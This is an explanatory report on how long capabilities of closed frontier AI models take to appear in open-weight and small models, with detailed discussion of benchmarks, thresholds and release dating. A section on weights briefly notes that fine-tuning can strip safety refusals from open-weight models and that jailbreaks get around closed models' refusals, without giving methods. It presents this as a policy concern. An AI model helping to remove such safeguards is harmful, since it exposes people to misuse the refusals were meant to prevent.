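# How long frontier AI capabilities take to reach open-weight models

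## Closed, open-weight and small models, and the delay between them

The most capable AI models usually reach the public first as services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run them on their own or their partners' computers, and customers send requests and get answers without getting a copy of the model. Some months later another developer, now most often a Chinese one, publishes a model of about the same ability for anyone to download. Later still, a model appears that does as well and runs on a single gaming graphics card. These delays determine roughly how long the first developer can charge for an ability that nobody gives away. If a closed model can break into company networks, they also determine roughly how long defenders have before attackers can run a model with the same ability in private.

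### Weights and what a download permits

A language model consists of a comparatively short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Developers find good values by training the model, which means repeatedly adjusting the weights using huge quantities of text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the finished weights gets the result of that work for only the cost of downloading them.

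Bengio and colleagues describe a seven-step scale of access to models. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. The next steps are models that people can use only through an app, models that other software can reach through an API (an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers), and models that customers can also adjust through the API. In all these cases the weights stay private and the model is closed. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights and run them, whatever the terms of the licence. DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples.

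People who download a model's weights can run it themselves, so a clinic or a law firm can keep confidential documents on its own machines. They can also change the model. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, can adapt it to legal drafting or to a minority language that large companies serve badly. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the refusals are stored in the weights, like the rest of the model's behavior, and more training can overwrite them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the cost and effort of removing safeguards this way as minimal. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safety training by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

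Closed models can be misused too. People regularly "jailbreak" them by finding wordings that get around the refusals. But the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Some developers have tried to build resistance into open-weight models before release. OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability even after hostile fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues, who describe this result, consider it uncertain how well such measures hold up against real attackers.

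An open-weight release also cannot be taken back. Hugging Face, the main online library of downloadable models, can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep it and upload it elsewhere. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can switch the model off. After an open-weight release, anyone who kept the file can still use that ability. The release date therefore marks a permanent change and is worth establishing accurately.

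### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. Open-source software comes with code that anyone may inspect, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, published a version for AI in 2024 that covers the code and data behind a model as well as the weights. Hardly any prominent developers meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

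A licence can have little effect on how a model is used in practice. Meta withholds Llama's training data and training code, and requires users to accept a policy that forbids military use. In November 2024, TIME recounted a Reuters report that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had nonetheless built a military tool on an old version of Llama.

The difference between open weights and open source is serious for science, because nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone or check what went into it, but it matters much less for dating the spread of a capability. Someone who wants to run a model or remove its safeguards needs the weights but not the training data. Several Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 are therefore open-weight models, even though Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks AI progress, labels their weights "restricted use".

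### Benchmarks and the frontier

Showing that one model has caught up with another requires testing both. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or general-knowledge questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face complained to TIME that the word "capabilities" has no agreed definition. Benchmark scores are usually used instead. They cover less than the ability people care about, but they measure every model in the same way.

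Any one benchmark covers only a few skills, so Epoch AI also combines the results of many into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The version that Bengio and colleagues reproduce uses 39 benchmarks. ECI points have no natural meaning, so it helps to compare scores with those of known models. The original March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

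The frontier is the best capability that any model has shown up to a given date, so it can rise or stay level but never fall. Researchers can also plot a frontier for a single class of models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) does this for open and for proprietary models, using ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote between competing models' answers. On such a chart, the vertical distance between the two lines is the gap in score, and the horizontal distance is the gap in time. If progress speeds up while open-weight models stay four months behind, the score gap widens even though the delay has not changed.

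### Three dates for each threshold

To measure the delay, fix a capability threshold in advance: a score on a benchmark, or a task that a model either completes or does not. Call it *θ*. Then find three release dates:

- *C*(*θ*), for the first closed model that reaches *θ*
- *O*(*θ*), for the first open-weight model that reaches it
- *S*(*θ*), for the first small open-weight model that reaches it

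Each date is a first crossing. The open-weight lag is *O*(*θ*) − *C*(*θ*), and the lag for small models is *S*(*θ*) − *C*(*θ*).

A simple case begins with o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in a long intermediate text before it answers. Take its ECI score as the threshold. These are the dates and scores in Epoch AI's data:

| Release date | Model | Class | ECI score |
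|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | closed | 135.97 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 133.13 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 139.86 |

DeepSeek-V3 fell short of the threshold and DeepSeek-R1 passed it. From o1-preview to R1 is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

Even in this example, the lag depends on which model is used as the reference point. R1 caught up with o1-preview's score but not with that of the full o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December 2024 and which scores 142.83. Bengio and colleagues do call R1's performance comparable to o1's on a number of benchmarks. DeepSeek's updated R1, released more than five months after o1, still scored slightly lower than o1, at 142.19. These scores are also estimates, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for o1-preview, about 133 to 143, includes the scores of both R1 and V3.

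The third date is harder to fix. R1 can't be used to set it because R1 is far too large for a home computer. The main obstacle is memory. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, and a high-end consumer graphics card holds 24 or 32. A small open-weight model is one that fits on a single such card or a stated equivalent. Every claim about small models has to include the size limit, since cards differ and compression can shrink a model considerably.

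Along with R1, DeepSeek published smaller models trained on R1's outputs, including one built on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's data contain no ECI score for that model, so they don't show whether a small model reached o1-preview's score the day R1 was released. Two small models from the first half of 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B (131.14) and Mistral's Magistral Small (133.18), scored below o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more general finding from August 2025 that models for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

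### How the question arose

In 2022 Ben Cottier traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months but did not publish a paper about it until December 2021. The first model that Cottier judged to be both open and as good as GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

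That figure depends on judgements about which models count as equally good and which count as open. Cottier counted a model as equally good if its benchmark results were within 2% of GPT-3's, a cut-off Cottier called "somewhat arbitrary". OPT-175B only just qualified, as it was about 2% less accurate on average over the 14 benchmarks with results for both models. The figure also treats OPT-175B as open, although Meta gave out the weights only on application. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get them. Cottier was 90% confident that, as of 15 November 2022, no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and immediately downloadable by anyone. If so, the delay by this stricter standard had already lasted about two and a half years.

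Cottier attributed the delay in matching GPT-3 mainly to the computing power required, and after that to scarce expertise. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, partly because newer chips did the same work for less money. The richest followers, Google and DeepMind, already had the engineers, data and machines, but they didn't know how useful such a model would be until OpenAI announced GPT-3. Their case suggests that a lag can shrink once everyone knows what is worth building, and keeping weights private does not prevent this.

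Using a model was far cheaper than making one. Cottier estimated that a person running BLOOM, a downloadable model similar to GPT-3, could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 in computing costs. Generating as many words with GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000.

Cottier later led a larger study at Epoch AI, published in 2024, that compared hundreds of notable models released since 2018 by their benchmark results and the amount of computing used to train them. According to a summary by Özcan and colleagues, open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Cottier told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, took 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The study treated the lag as time for governments and AI companies to examine a new capability before it became available in open models.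 Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos said regulators could concentrate on closed models, which have an owner to regulate, if the gap was widening, but would face a much harder problem if it was narrowing.

Epoch expected the gap to narrow, and DeepSeek narrowed it with R1. Meta's next model, Llama 4, had seemed the likeliest to do so, and TIME had suggested that it might. Llama 4 Maverick came out after R1, in April 2025, and scored 133.13 on the ECI, level with DeepSeek-V3 and below o1-preview, which had been released seven months earlier.

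Estimates from 2026 mostly run from about two months to about nine, and estimates for a single model can span that range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, 2.2 months behind its closed equal. The discussion of *How far behind are open models* gives two lags for the same model, the longer of which is eight to nine months. Lags are easiest to calculate for capabilities that open-weight models already have. Closed models have crossed some thresholds that no open-weight model has yet crossed, and for these only the minimum lag is known. Leaving them out makes the delay look shorter than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing, and filling in a guessed date presents a forecast as an observation.

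## What counts as reaching the same capability

On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used other tests, including competition mathematics, and measured a lag of 8.5 months, from o1-preview's release in September 2024 to the updated R1 of May 2025. Both figures could be right, because "as good as o1" can refer to many different thresholds.

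To date when models reach a capability, a threshold must specify a test, the version of that test, the settings under which the models run, and a minimum score. Changing any of these creates a new threshold, which models may first reach on a different date.

### A score on one benchmark

The simplest threshold is a percentage on a single test, such as 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In April 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported scores of 44% for GPT-5.5 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed, and 34% to 36% for the three leading open-weight models, so only the closed models had crossed 40%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the gap was wider on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where GPT-5.5 scored 27% and the three open-weight models scored 4% to 12%. On the company's composite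 index, the best of the open-weight models scored 54, only 6 points behind GPT-5.5's 60.

A crossing of this kind shows that a model correctly answered a certain share of the questions on one test. This is easy to check but is weak evidence of other skills. The percentage can also be misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A score of 80% doesn't mean the same thing on every test.

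### A level on a composite index

The ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability *a*, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *k*. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as ability increases.

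For example, GPT-5 has an ability of 150, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The ability exceeds the difficulty by 4.6, and 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.966)), or 72%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score there is 59%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ability of 130, has expected scores of about 4% on ARC-AGI and 23% on WeirdML.

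Solving the formula for ability shows that a model needs about 152 for an expected score of 80% on ARC-AGI and about 163 for the same score on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model typical of the frontier would reach 80% on WeirdML about nine months after one did so on ARC-AGI, although the two tests are equally difficult by the index's definition.

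Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the actual scores. The scores alone can't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. (Ho and colleagues, who described the original method, instead set one benchmark's difficulty to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65.) Because the two anchor values are fixed, they have no margin of error. A threshold of 150 means "as able as GPT-5", but a threshold of 155 doesn't correspond to an anchor model.

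The ECI combines results from a range of tests, so one lucky result matters less when judging whether an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. But the method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one on the index and still be worse at the work a particular user needs. Cloutier and colleagues write that the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than the closed Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

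### How refits and new versions move a crossing

As new results come in, Epoch AI fits the whole index again. A new result can change the estimated difficulty or slope of a benchmark, and that changes the estimated ability of every model with a score on it. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data. A slight shift is enough to move a crossing, as three sets of Epoch AI's scores from 2026 show for a threshold of 155:

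| Data from | GPT-5.2 Pro (released 11 December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | First crossing of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 154.19 | 155.28 | 155.89 | 5 February 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | 154.72 | 155.55 | 155.85 | 5 February 2026 |
| 1 September 2026 | 155.07 | 154.98 | 156.22 | 11 December 2025 |

GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose by 0.88 points between Epoch AI's May and September scores, and the first crossing moved 56 days earlier. Any lag measured from that crossing would grow by 56 days if the open-weight date stayed the same. GPT-5.2 Pro's uncertainty range in September, 153.04 to 157.24, is far wider than the 0.88-point gain. Epoch AI likewise notes that some changes at the top of its list of leading models rest on differences too small to be statistically significant.

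With the ECI, a researcher can at least take both dates from the same set of scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is harder to use over long periods, because it is a weighted average of test results and the company keeps replacing the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index from January to November 2026. None of the nine tests in the latest version, v5.0.1, was in the index in its present form before September.

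A score of 50 on this index is harder to reach on v4.1 than on v4.0. In April 2026, on v4.0, six developers had a model above 50, and three of them were developers of open-weight models. In July, on v4.1, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) again counted six, "up from two in early June". At least four of April's six developers had therefore dropped below 50 by early June because the new version was harder. Someone who joined the two series would date an open-weight model's crossing of 50 from the old version and perhaps a closed model's from the new one.

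Smaller updates can also change whether a model near the threshold counts as having reached it. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded one dataset and the AI models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. In September it extended a time limit in one programming test from 60 to 300 seconds, so correct but slow programs no longer counted as failures.

### A task length completed half the time

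METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, measures ability by the length of tasks. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks and now uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length *t* is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR runs each model several times on each task and fits this curve:

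chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of *h* as the ability and the logarithm of *t* as the difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

If the threshold is a two-hour horizon, a model that reaches it should succeed about half the time on METR's two-hour tasks. This doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and its tasks are tidier than most real work. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length.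 Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The date when a model first reaches a given time horizon depends on the tasks in the set. When METR enlarged and corrected its set in January 2026, o3's horizon rose from 94 to 121 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The first model to reach two hours was GPT-5 (August 2025) on the old set but o3 (April 2025) on the new one, which moved the date nearly four months earlier. o3's new estimate is only one minute above two hours, and its uncertainty range is 74 to 201 minutes. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

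Long horizons are even less certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The choice of curve also affects estimates near the top of the range, and can make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

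METR also doesn't test every model. When it updated its list in May 2026, it had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The first model on the list to pass a threshold may therefore not be the first capable of passing it.

### A named task done end to end

The most concrete threshold is a single task that a model either completes or doesn't, such as taking over a simulated company network or proving a stated theorem. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, has many of these, including installing Windows XP. A run succeeds only if it passes every automatic check.

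A threshold based on completing a specific job needs no index or fitted curve, and crossing it is direct evidence that a model can do that job. But the evidence covers only that job, and the score doesn't show when a model is close to succeeding, because failing at the last step earns the same zero as failing at the first. A single success can also be luck, so the threshold has to specify the number of attempts and how many must succeed.

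*louismegatron's shortform*, a forum note, gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. A model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times. Someone who can recognise a success and discard the failures may need only one success, while a business that wants to leave a process unattended needs something closer to success on every attempt. More attempts don't help on tasks that a model always fails, and METR found many such tasks for GPT-5.

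### Hard cases

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best models score close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index for this reason. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 95% to 98% takes about 4.5 ECI points, or about four months of progress at the frontier. A few errors in the answer key could hide this difference. Two models that both score 97% may be far apart in ability, so a lag measured near the ceiling can be far too short. A 60% threshold on the same test is still usable, and past crossings of it remain valid, because the test could distinguish models at that level.

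**A threshold chosen after the scores are known.** Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because a test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. But they chose the tests and the reference models knowing how each era had gone, and the choice affects the answer. In the latest era, open-weight models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. The scoring also depends on later releases, because the best result of each era counts as 100. If the best model gets 80% on a test, a model with 60% scores 75, but if a later model gets 90%, the same 60% scores only 67. The comparison still has some use, but a reader can't tell how different the lags would have been with other reasonable choices.

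**Questions leaked into training data.** A model that has seen the answers can reach a score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers can also inflate scores somewhat without a leak, by training on tasks that closely resemble the test. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this, which would make lags look shorter than they are on public tests. Private benchmarks reduce the problem, but a lower score on private questions doesn't prove cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of almost 12 hours on all of METR's tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, so it passes an eight-hour threshold only on the full set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 is generally good at, and METR's analyst suspected that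 the small number of tasks explained the gap.

**Heavy computation or special tools.** GPT-5.2 Pro is a slower, more expensive version of GPT-5.2. The standard version scored 153.31 in the September data, so excluding Pro versions moves the first crossing of ECI 155 from December to 5 February 2026. Both dates are informative, because a customer willing to pay for Pro could already use that level of ability in December. But if the closed model gets extra computing time or repeated attempts, the open-weight model has to get them too, or the lag will partly measure the difference in computation. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects results. On the same tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old test software and 78 with the new. The ECI doesn't capture all of these differences, since Epoch AI lists the same score for GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning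 settings.

### Fix the threshold before looking for the first model

These cases show why a comparison should specify the test, version, settings and level before anyone looks up which model got there first. A complete entry might read "an ECI score of at least 155 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, by central estimate, Pro versions included". Anyone with that file will arrive at the same date, 11 December 2025. For a named task, the settings include the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts.

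The entry should also state whether a score just below the threshold counts. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as matching GPT-4o, although it scored 94.1 on their composite and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Under the definition used here, DeepSeek-V3 did not match GPT-4o unless the threshold allowed for a margin from the start.

When models are already out, researchers know the scores before they choose a capability level. To avoid picking only convenient levels, they can use evenly spaced ones, such as every fifth ECI point, and report the lag at each. When an index changes version, the old threshold doesn't carry over, and researchers have to take both the closed and the open-weight date from the new scores before calculating a new lag. Some models will have no new score. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models handles this sensibly by listing "N/A" for a model without a published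 total on v5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, even if it had a score on v4.3.2.

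## Dating the first closed and the first open-weight model

Researchers who apply the same threshold to the same scores can still get different lags if they date models differently. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. That gap is almost as long as the lag from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1. Researchers therefore need rules for choosing dates as well as thresholds.

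### Which event counts

A developer can announce a model, give it to selected partners, open it to all customers and publish its weights, each on a different day. Many developers skip some of these steps.

| Model | Announced | Restricted access | General access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | – | 16 April 2025 | not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | April 2026 | – | not published |
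| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | – | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |

Rivals can learn from an announcement what is possible, but outsiders usually can't check the claims, and the developer may change the model before releasing it. For example, Epoch AI's score for o3 is for the version released on 16 April 2025, so it doesn't establish what the version announced in December 2024 would have scored.

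The best default date for a closed model is the first day of general access, when any customer can use it and any tester can examine it. Earlier, restricted access matters for some questions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could start looking for flaws in their own software in April. A study of how much time defenders get should start from that date, while a study of how long Anthropic can charge the public for an ability should start from general access. A researcher must not start some rows at the announcement and others at the release, because the lags would not be comparable.

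Release dates also leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a model and that Z.ai probably takes days. If a closed developer holds a model for three months, an open-weight developer holds an equally good one for a week, and the open-weight release comes four months after the closed one, the companies finished their models almost seven months apart. The lag between releases measures how much later people outside the companies got the capability in an open-weight model, and it can be much shorter than the lag between the dates the companies finished their models.

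An open-weight model's release date is the day the public could first download its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, confirms that it released them that day, 11 days after the service began. Before the release, the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), already displayed a countdown, and 1,821 people had signed up to wait for the weights. The upload date of the weight files is therefore a safer measure of the release date than the page's creation date, which is too early.

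Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 for subscribers to its coding plan and gave selected security partners access for testing. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August. If Z.ai changed the model in between, the launch scores are for a different version from the one people can download, and the tests should be rerun on the released weights.

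The open-weight date for both models should have stayed blank until the weights were uploaded, however firm the promise to release them. News reports can also leave the date uncertain by a day or two. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), about Moonshot's next flagship, appeared on 5 November, so the weights were released no later than that day. The upload history would give the exact date.

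A model whose weights are released after its launch counts as closed until then. Kimi K3, for example, was closed for 11 days, from 16 to 27 July, because people could use it only through Moonshot's service. This affects the measured lag only when no other company's closed model is ahead. eWeek reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If no other model reached 84% first, GLM-5.3 was the first closed model to do so, on 14 August, and the first open-weight model to do so, on 28 August, which gives a lag of 14 days. If Z.ai's service were not counted as closed, there would be no closed crossing before the open-weight one, and the lag would be negative once a closed model reached 84%.

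### Which models are eligible

Under a general-access rule, an unreleased model can't count as a crossing, even if its developer has published its scores. The rule applies separately to each model in a family. Meta published most of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, but Epoch AI lists the 34-billion-parameter one as unreleased, so its score of 104.33 can't be used to date an open-weight crossing.

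Previews should count if the public can use them. Excluding them would remove o1-preview, which people were already using for real work, and would let developers postpone a crossing by keeping "preview" in a model's name. The rule should cover anonymous previews too. A model called Ox Alpha quickly became popular with users of OpenRouter, a site that offers many developers' models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) shows that Ox Alpha's developer was known by 27 August 2026. The public could use the model before that date but could not download it. Nobody could have attributed its results to Z.ai before the model was identified, so a dataset has to allow corrections to old rows.

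Licences don't affect eligibility here. GLM-5.3's own licence permits commercial use. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, only organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion need a safety review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. MiniMax-M2.7, another Chinese model, has a non-commercial licence. Recording the licence is still useful because a company that wants to sell a product may have to wait for a later model.

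Each score should be dated by the release of the exact version tested. Epoch AI's table has separate columns for version release date and publication date, but the publication date is often that of the first model in the family. The September 2025 version of Kimi K2, for example, has a publication date of 11 July, which would date its score 56 days too early. The table has no separate column for the day the weights were released, so that date has to be checked elsewhere for staged releases like Kimi K3's.

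### Why the first model over a line is often a lucky one

A score is an estimate of ability, and it would come out slightly differently with other questions or another run. Suppose five open-weight models all have a true ability of 143, two points below a threshold of 145, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of two points. Each model then has a 16% chance of scoring at least 145. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

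1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

So the data will probably show a crossing even though no model has reached the threshold. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, so those two points equal about seven weeks of progress. In practice, models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors, which makes a false crossing somewhat less likely than in this example. The problem remains, though, because picking the first score above the threshold favours models whose errors happened to be positive.

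Lucky scores can also make the closed date too early, so some of the error cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. How much cancels depends on how many models of each class are near the threshold and how noisy their scores are. If ten open-weight models and only two closed ones were just below the threshold, luck would tend to move the open-weight date earlier by more than the closed date, and the measured lag would be too short.

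One remedy is to count a crossing only when a model's whole uncertainty range lies above the threshold. This excludes most lucky results, but it also puts models with few test results at a disadvantage, because their ranges are wide even if they are very capable. Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule for its average gap, counting a model as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled datasets. Another remedy is to test the first crosser again and judge it by the new results alone, since averaging them with the old score would keep part of the luck. Repeating the same questions only corrects for randomness in the model's answers, so the tester needs new questions if the old ones happen to suit the model.

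Most researchers using a public index can't rerun the evaluations behind it. It is sensible for them to use the central estimate as the main rule, because anyone can check it, and to report the date under the stricter rule beside it. If the two dates are far apart, readers know not to rely on either.

### When an earlier model was never tested

As with METR's time horizons, an untested model may have crossed an ECI threshold before any scored model did, because Epoch AI scores a model only if it has enough results on public benchmarks. If so, the true date is interval-censored, meaning that it lies between the untested model's release and the recorded crossing.

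If both crossing dates are intervals, the lag has a range too:

- shortest lag = earliest possible open-weight date − latest possible closed date
- longest lag = latest possible open-weight date − earliest possible closed date

Extending these ranges back to every untested model would make them too wide to be useful, but the researcher can exclude many of those models. MiniMax-M2, from October 2025, has no score, but its successor M2.5 scored 147.44 four months later, so M2 is unlikely to have reached 150. Because this is a judgement, not a measurement, the row should name the untested models that the researcher considered plausible.

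### Two examples: ECI 145 and ECI 150

Epoch AI's May 2026 table shows how much these choices matter. At a threshold of 145, the obvious pair is o3, which scored 147.27, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which scored 145.81 and came out on 25 July 2025. The lag is 100 days if counted from o3's release, or 217 days from its announcement.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro before o3, on 25 March 2025, and it scored 145.07. The public could use it, so it sets the closed date under the rules above.

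| Rule at ECI 145 | First closed crossing | First open-weight crossing | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements count | o3, 20 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 217 days |
| General access, previews included | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 122 days |
| General access, previews excluded | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 100 days |
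| Whole uncertainty range above 145 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 173 days |

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have crossed the line by luck. The March version cleared it by 0.07 points, the May version fell below it at 142.80, and the June version was above it again at 146.72. Google may have made the model worse for a month, or the March score may have been a little high. The scores aren't enough to tell which, but the effect on the lag is modest because o3 followed Gemini by only 22 days.

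Luck on the open-weight side could affect the lag more. Qwen's score has an uncertainty range of 142.32 to 152.99, and the next scored open-weight model to reach 145 was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September. If Qwen had scored one point lower, the lag from Gemini would have been 188 days instead of 122.

Untested models could also change these dates. OpenAI's o1-pro, which became available to software developers on 19 March 2025, six days before Gemini, has no ECI score. To reach 145, it would have had to score 2.17 points higher than the standard o1. The five later Pro models with scores beat their standard versions by between 0.21 and 1.60 points, so o1-pro probably fell short. Among open-weight models, MiniMax-M1, released on 13 June 2025, also has no score. The 122-day gap is therefore a good central estimate, but neither the start date nor the end date is certain.

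GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was the first closed model to score at least 150. The first open-weight model to do so was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60 and came out 256 days later, on 20 April 2026.

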